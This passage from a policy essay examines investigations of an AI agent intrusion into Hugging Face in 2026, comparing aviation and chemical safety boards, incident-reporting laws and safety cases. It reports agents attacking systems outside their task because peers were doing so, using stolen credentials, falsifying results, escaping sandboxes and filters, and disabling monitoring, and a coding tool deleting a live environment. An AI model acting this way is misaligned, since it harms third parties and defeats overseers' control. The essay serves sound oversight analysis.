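The agents do not seem to have thought they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood this was not allowed. It found that agents often recognised their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and the team saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sample is too small to estimate reliably what percentage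 of agents recognised the behaviour as unintended.

A few agents held back. One recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay out of it. A second had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided to do neither, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent on the message board. When another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), the third agent dropped the idea.

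These agents were exceptions. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The few agents that considered alerting a person gave reasons for not doing so. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw nobody to tell. Some reported the problem to the message board, as if the other agents were in charge. The lack of a reporting channel may therefore have contributed to the intrusion, and a developer could easily provide one. However, the agents that said they could not report the problem did not look for a way to do so, so they might not have used a channel even if they had one.

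This evidence makes it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood their limits. Yet OpenAI found that a product's harness and instructions greatly reduced such behaviour. This may be because an agent can recognise a limit but give it little weight, and the product's instructions increase that weight. Investigators could test this by re-running the agent with only a reminder of its limits added.

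### Whether "cognitive error" is the right term

Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, including cases in which an agent performs an unintended one. By this definition, an agent that joined the attack made an error in decision-making, a category that includes choosing the wrong goal or giving a goal the wrong priority. They stress that "cognitive error" is an analytic category and does not imply a human-like mind.

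"Error" is still a misleading term for an agent that did what its training had rewarded, because it suggests a lapse that better reasoning would correct. A more capable agent with the same habit might have attacked Hugging Face sooner. The training needs to change, and Ezell and colleagues list rewarding the wrong behaviour as a system factor. Investigators should record the habit under that factor, because a report that lists only the agent's bad decision may lead the developer to look for a smarter model.

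Investigators can separate the two kinds of case by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known the facts. The false belief about the scorer was an error in this sense. One agent made the same kind of error when it wrongly predicted, from very little data, when containers would next reset and told others to prepare. But agents that knew Hugging Face was out of bounds attacked it anyway.

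The test relies on the chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The link to training is also an inference. OpenAI observed that cheating and probing became more common during training, but has not reported a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards.

### User error or AI error

An AI coding tool deleted a cloud environment and set off the 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon publicly blamed user error, not AI error. It said misconfigured access controls caused the outage, and that the same thing could have happened with another tool or by hand.

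Amazon has a good argument that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the tool decided. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. An engineer with the same access might well have looked for a less drastic repair. Blaming the AI explains the choice but leaves the same access in place for the next tool. Under Ezell and colleagues' categories, an investigator can record excessive access as a contextual factor and the deletion as a poor decision by the agent. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it had a commercial reason to mention only the excessive access.

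A management decision may also have contributed. Huang reports that, weeks before the outage, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. An analyst using HFACS would list this target as a possible organisational influence. Huang gives no evidence of a link beyond the timing, so the analyst would need to ask in interviews whether the target had led engineers to grant access too freely.

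Huang objects to asking who gave an agent too much authority. He would instead ask at what level people had authorised the agent, and whether the harm occurred at that level. Amazon's engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had approved the outcome. Huang's questions are a good way to find a missing control, such as a confirmation before the tool replaces a live environment. The company still has to decide who was responsible for providing that control.

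The forms companies use to report incidents can influence which cause they give. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's form lists human error as a category of cause and also asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The European Commission's form first asks, "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes for the final report. A company in Amazon's position could truthfully answer that question with "human error", and someone who later compared a thousand such reports might not learn that an AI tool had chosen the deletion.

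Sidhu and colleagues also describe a classification in which analysts mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". That would suit early reports better, because a company could name several possible causes without claiming to have proved any of them.

### Where to stop asking why

Critics of root cause analysis argue that a root cause is only the point at which investigators stopped. Rasmussen argued in 1990 that people trace events backwards until they reach something familiar that they know how to correct, and then call it the cause. Nothing in the events marks that point. A decision to let many agents share one server lay behind the flaw in OpenAI's package server, and that decision was presumably made for reasons of cost and convenience. A supplier, a security team and a regulator could each stop at a different place without making a factual mistake.

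Rules that require a root cause but no particular method give a company a lot of freedom. Ezell and colleagues found this problem in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It called for a root cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not explained how to carry one out or what information to use.

An agreement made before an investigation can also determine where the search for causes stops. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's safeguards had been effective. They therefore could not have named a training reward or a missing safeguard as the root cause, however good their evidence.

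Knowing the outcome also affects the search. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who knew how an event had ended judged that ending more likely than those who did not, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The people who responded to the alert of 27 June did not know, as anyone reading about it now does, that agents would break into Hugging Face two weeks later.

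Investigators can reduce this bias by separating what people knew at the time from what emerged later. On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board but not about the agents' administrator rights. Investigators can fairly ask why the known facts did not lead the responders to stop the run, but not judge them as if they had known what emerged later.

Investigators could also give the same facts, mixed with harmless alerts, to on-call staff at other companies who do not know the outcome. If most of them let the run continue, OpenAI would gain little by retraining its own responders and should change the rule they follow.

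Defenders of root cause analysis reply that investigators have to stop somewhere. OpenAI could not leave its tests suspended until someone had written a complete history of the package server. A list of forty contributing factors may be less useful than one clear cause, because managers can fix the easiest factor and claim to have acted.

The reply justifies having a stopping rule, but not leaving the rule unstated and calling the result a "root" cause. Investigators could continue until they have found at least one cause for each of the security, training and management teams to correct. They could then stop when further questions produce no new remedy or the evidence runs out, and report which happened. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July would not have met this standard, because it dealt only with the server, not with why the agents tried to get out or the decision to let the run continue.

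## Who investigates, and whether the findings change anything

Investigators' powers, as well as their methods, determine how far they can trace the causes of an incident. The outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents in August 2026 agreed beforehand not to ask how training had shaped the agents' behaviour or whether the safeguards had worked. An airline or a chemical company in the United States cannot set such limits on the federal boards that investigate its accidents.

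### Powers without penalties

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because a department that regulates airlines may have to criticise its own rules after a crash. The president nominates the board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. NTSB investigators can enter accident sites, test wreckage, question witnesses and issue subpoenas for documents or testimony.

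The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write regulations. Its investigations are fact-finding proceedings without opposing parties, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This lets the Board state the probable cause of a crash without deciding who has to pay for it. Victims can still sue, and courts can use facts that individual investigators recorded.

The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines send engineers, who know the aircraft best, to work on the investigation. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB writes the analysis alone. An outside investigator at an AI company will need similar help from its staff. The investigator's independence depends on who chooses the questions and who decides what to publish.

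The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does similar work for accidents at chemical plants. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It has subpoena power but cannot impose fines. Since 2020, companies have had to notify it within eight hours of a chemical release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The CSB wrote that rule only after a court ordered it to, almost 30 years after Congress had asked for one.

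The CSB has had a budget of about $14 million a year. METR reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, partly to investigate AI incidents. Private investigators of AI incidents may therefore have enough money, but they cannot compel a company to cooperate.

Even boards with strong powers depend on others to act on their findings. In 2017 an Air Canada airliner nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where four aircraft were waiting. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours and recorded over the near miss, so in 2018 the NTSB recommended recorders that keep 25 hours. The aviation regulator had not required them by January 2024, when the recording from the Alaska Airlines panel accident was also overwritten. Congress ordered the change later that year. The CSB has had less success with combustible dust explosions. It asked the workplace safety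 regulator for a dust standard in 2006. An explosion at a sugar refinery killed 14 people in 2008, and the regulator abandoned work on the standard in 2017.

The NTSB at least lets the public see when its recommendations haven't been acted on. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation, and the Board publishes the status of each one until it is closed. By the Board's own count, recipients have acted on more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

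### Reporting a near miss without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

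The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to collect warnings about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof that they filed a report, and warn anyone who can correct an urgent hazard.

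A reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence. This applies only if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. ASRS has received more than two million reports. They are useful for discovering hazards but not for calculating how often those hazards occur, because reporting is voluntary.

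The alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 would have suited such a system. A responder who had seen agents exchanging messages through the package server could have reported this without accusing a colleague. A ten-day limit would have expired on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

Copying the system would be difficult, though. Thousands of flights resemble one another, so removing a pilot's name usually protects the pilot. Only a handful of companies run tens of thousands of agents in one evaluation, so a useful description of the event might identify the company. The organisation that collects the reports could delay publication or combine several cases, but urgent warnings would have to go out at once. Employees would need protection from their employer, whose trade secrets they might reveal, as well as from a regulator.

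### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the METR–Redwood team agreed on the terms of their inquiry on 29 July. The three investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

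OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Six of the inquiry's seven questions resembled ones that METR had published the day before the agreement, on topics such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

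Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their published report. It removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used, and it allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company. They kept the right to describe the terms of the inquiry and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. They report that it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the published report.

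There is a good case for this arrangement. The report appeared 44 days after the attack ended, while the NTSB often needs one to two years for a final report, though in speed and scope it is closer to the preliminary report that the NTSB usually publishes after about a month. The investigators also used their freedom to contradict OpenAI on the agents' main motive and to report finding falsified results in agents' transcripts, which would have been hard for an outsider to discover. Without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning.

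Critics object that the company could have refused at any point. According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Other critics object to the small team, the narrow period and the lack of access to the main model, and some say that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent.

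Wijk and colleagues concede that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future cooperation influenced their judgement when drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. There is no sign that they suppressed a finding. Still, NTSB investigators do not face the same pressure, because they do not need an invitation from a manufacturer such as Boeing to investigate.

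The inquiry is therefore good evidence on the questions it answered, but it cannot support a claim that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that its remedies will work, because the investigators assessed neither.

### METR's larger proposal

METR's 28 July proposal goes much further than the inquiry METR then carried out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, then judge whether the developer's planned corrections would remove the cause.

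| Access that METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
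| Retraining with parts of the data removed, to test their influence | Outside the agreed scope |

The last item in the table would be the strongest test of whether a reward in training caused the behaviour, because it changes only the suspected cause. It is also the most expensive, and METR lists it only as an addition for especially thorough investigations. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

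METR bases its call partly on 44 incidents that it documented in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents had broken out of sandboxes, given themselves extra permissions or invented results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident on one scale for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and another for deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Using both scales distinguishes an agent that openly breaks a rule from one that commits a smaller breach and lies about it.

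The 44 incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but not how often it occurs. METR learned of these incidents because companies looked for them and chose to share them, so a company with better monitoring could appear to have worse agents.

Wider access would carry risks, because investigators would hold unreleased models, details of training and descriptions of security weaknesses. METR says it had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes no sensitive information was exposed. A federal investigator would also need protection from such attacks, and running the most sensitive tests on the developer's premises might be safer than copying a model.

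### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that selects job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority and investigate them. Until it has informed the authority, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

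Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. It also requires a root cause analysis, progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

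California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with very large amounts of computing power) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it follows California's definitions closely but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Near misses | Internal use | Causal analysis |
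|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | Largely no | Investigation required, no method given |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Only as data connected to a serious incident | Yes, but doubtful for a model that never reaches the market | Yes |
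| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the emergency services office | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen models; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only the deception category | Yes, and the report must mention it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to an office in the financial regulator | Much the same as California | 72 hours | As in California | As in California | No |

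OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If all these rules had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July, to the AI Office by 25 July and to California by 4 August. California's law probably did not cover it. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law's deception category might apply, because agents falsified results in their transcripts. The state would then have to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

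Probably no rule anywhere would have required a report of the events of 27 June. Responders knew that agents had reached machines outside their task, but they did not know of anyone who had been harmed. An airline mechanic who observed something comparable could have reported it voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

### Official inquiries and a lawsuit

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, as Axios first reported. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. In his letter, quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, he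 also asks about "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, had already sent his own letter with a deadline of 24 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Such letters put public pressure on a company, but it has to answer only if a committee issues a subpoena.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for defective products, as other manufacturers are. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators supported Painter's request, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Democrats may soon control the inquiry. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating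 the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party takes control of both houses and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually focuses on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may examine what OpenAI told customers about safety without reconstructing why the agents behaved as they did.

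California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), Hugging Face preferred not to go to court, but Bonta considered the incident a danger to the public. He alleges unfair competition, based partly on misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and no court has ruled on either.

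The complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Australian investigators could check this against the websites' logs, which would be better evidence than OpenAI's account alone.

Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing that the outside investigators used. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. More importantly, the state is asking for court orders that would make the company change its practices, a power that no investigator of the July intrusion has had.

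The lawsuit also shows why aviation keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning blame. OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the state is now using that figure against it. Bonta has a fair reason, since he alleges that OpenAI misled the public and disclosed only a minority of these cases. But another company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to record fewer incidents.

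OpenAI cites its openness as a defence. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson lists the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among its responses to the intrusion. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he objects that the state is singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. METR's 44 incidents give this objection some support, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were sufficient.

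Liability and investigation can exist side by side, as they do after an air crash. Congress could empower a new board to compel evidence and could bar the use of the board's conclusions in suits for damages, while courts continued to decide who pays. Reports of near misses would need stronger protection than reports of accidents, because a company can keep near misses secret more easily.

### Sorting OpenAI's plan

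Safety engineers rank corrective measures with the hierarchy of controls. The best measures eliminate the hazard or replace it with something safer. Engineering controls come next and work whether or not people remember them, followed by administrative controls such as rules, training and warnings. For example, a factory can stop using a poisonous solvent, enclose the machine that uses it, or tell workers to stand back. The usual hierarchy ends with protective equipment for workers, which has no close counterpart for AI agent incidents.

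OpenAI's August plan is to secure its research infrastructure, monitor chains of thought, improve its models' alignment, and centralise its response to incidents. The table sorts these measures and the changes OpenAI made in July.

| Level | Measures | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate or replace | Remove the package server from research; withdraw the research model; offer stored copies of web pages in place of live ones | Someone introduces a similar service or trains a similar model |
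| Engineer | Separate network controls, stronger sandboxes, automated security tests, automatic stops | Wrong settings, or a gap that an agent finds first |
| Administer | Time limits for responding to alerts, rules for escalation, approval of restarts, a central response team | Staff misjudge an alert or are overloaded |

Monitoring belongs to two levels, because software raises the alarm but a person usually decides what to do. Alignment training is harder to place. If it reliably removed an agent's inclination to get round barriers, it would belong at the top, because it would remove the hazard at its source and reduce the need for containment. But nobody can confirm by inspecting a model that the inclination has gone, so for now engineers should rely on alignment training about as much as on safety training for workers, which helps but does not replace a guard on the machine.

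OpenAI did most of the elimination in July, when it removed things that had already caused trouble. The impossible tasks were probably the easiest hazard to eliminate. None of the plan's headings mentions them, although OpenAI could deal with them under reinforcement learning or evaluation. The emphasis on engineering is sensible because OpenAI has to keep testing dangerous abilities and cannot eliminate them altogether.

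Someone still needs to check that the company has carried out its plan. Each measure could have a named owner, a deadline and a test, and someone outside the responsible team could decide when to close it, as the NTSB does with its recommendations.

### What had changed by 20 September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in a training run got past network filtering and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models.

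Under the plan, technical controls were supposed to keep high-risk runs off the internet. The failure has three likely explanations, and each calls for a different correction. OpenAI may not yet have installed the controls for this run, which would mean it restarted work too early. The controls may have covered only cyber evaluations and other runs that OpenAI classed as high-risk, which would mean the classification was too narrow. Or the agent may have got past the controls, which would mean the redesign had a gap. An outside investigator could quickly determine which explanation is right from the run's settings and the dates of the changes.

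The earlier repairs had been similarly narrow. In July, OpenAI closed one flaw in the package server, and agents got out through another. By September the package server was gone, but an agent in a different kind of run still found a way out. OpenAI had removed a particular route, but agents apparently still looked for outside help when they were stuck, which was what had made the route dangerous.

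OpenAI's response had improved. In June, staff identified forbidden activity but let the run continue. In September, the company stopped the run, extended the pause to other work and disclosed the event within days. An administrative control had therefore worked better than an engineering control, although the hierarchy of controls ranks engineering controls as more effective. This is progress, but it makes the company more dependent on detecting the next escape.

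Later evidence about detection is mixed. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Later that month, one METR employee and one Redwood employee published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, but METR's list of publications doesn't give their exact number or severity. The test is still a good sign, because OpenAI let outsiders examine a safeguard, which the August inquiry had excluded. Repeating the test after the repairs would show whether the findings had changed anything.

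### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before training continues. The argument starts with a claim, divides this into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a training run, part of it might look like this:

1. **Main claim:** no agent in this run can reach an outside system without OpenAI noticing and stopping it before it does harm.
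2. **Containment:** the run has no open route to the internet. The evidence is a test from inside the sandbox on the day of the launch, and attempts by a capable agent to get out.
3. **Detection:** monitors notice attempts to escape. The evidence is the share of planted attempts they detect, including attempts to switch the monitors off.
4. **Response:** staff or an automatic stop can end the run in time. The evidence is a timed exercise.
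5. **Limits:** the case no longer holds if the model's abilities, tools or network access go beyond what engineers tested.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. They therefore had to show that the work was safe before it began, whereas an inspector would usually have to find a fault to stop it. Under a safety case with limits like those above, the evidence of 27 June that agents were reaching other machines would have ended OpenAI's permission to run the evaluation.

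Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company under commercial pressure has the same incentive to assume its system is safe. It could require the people who write its safety case to list the strongest reasons the safety claim might be false, and give a separate team the time and computing power to test them.

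A safety case for training must also account for the model changing after engineers test it at the start of a run. OpenAI saw probing become more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. The safety case would therefore need checkpoints at which engineers repeat the tests and stop the run if the results are outside the agreed limits. Approving a model only before its release would have been too late for the event of 20 September, which happened during training.

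The proposal's value will depend mainly on who can reject a safety case. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A written safety case would show others the basis for that confidence. But if OpenAI alone decides whether to accept its safety cases, the decision stays with the company that wants to resume training. An outside body could review each case at OpenAI's offices and publish only its decision and any conditions, keeping the technical details private.
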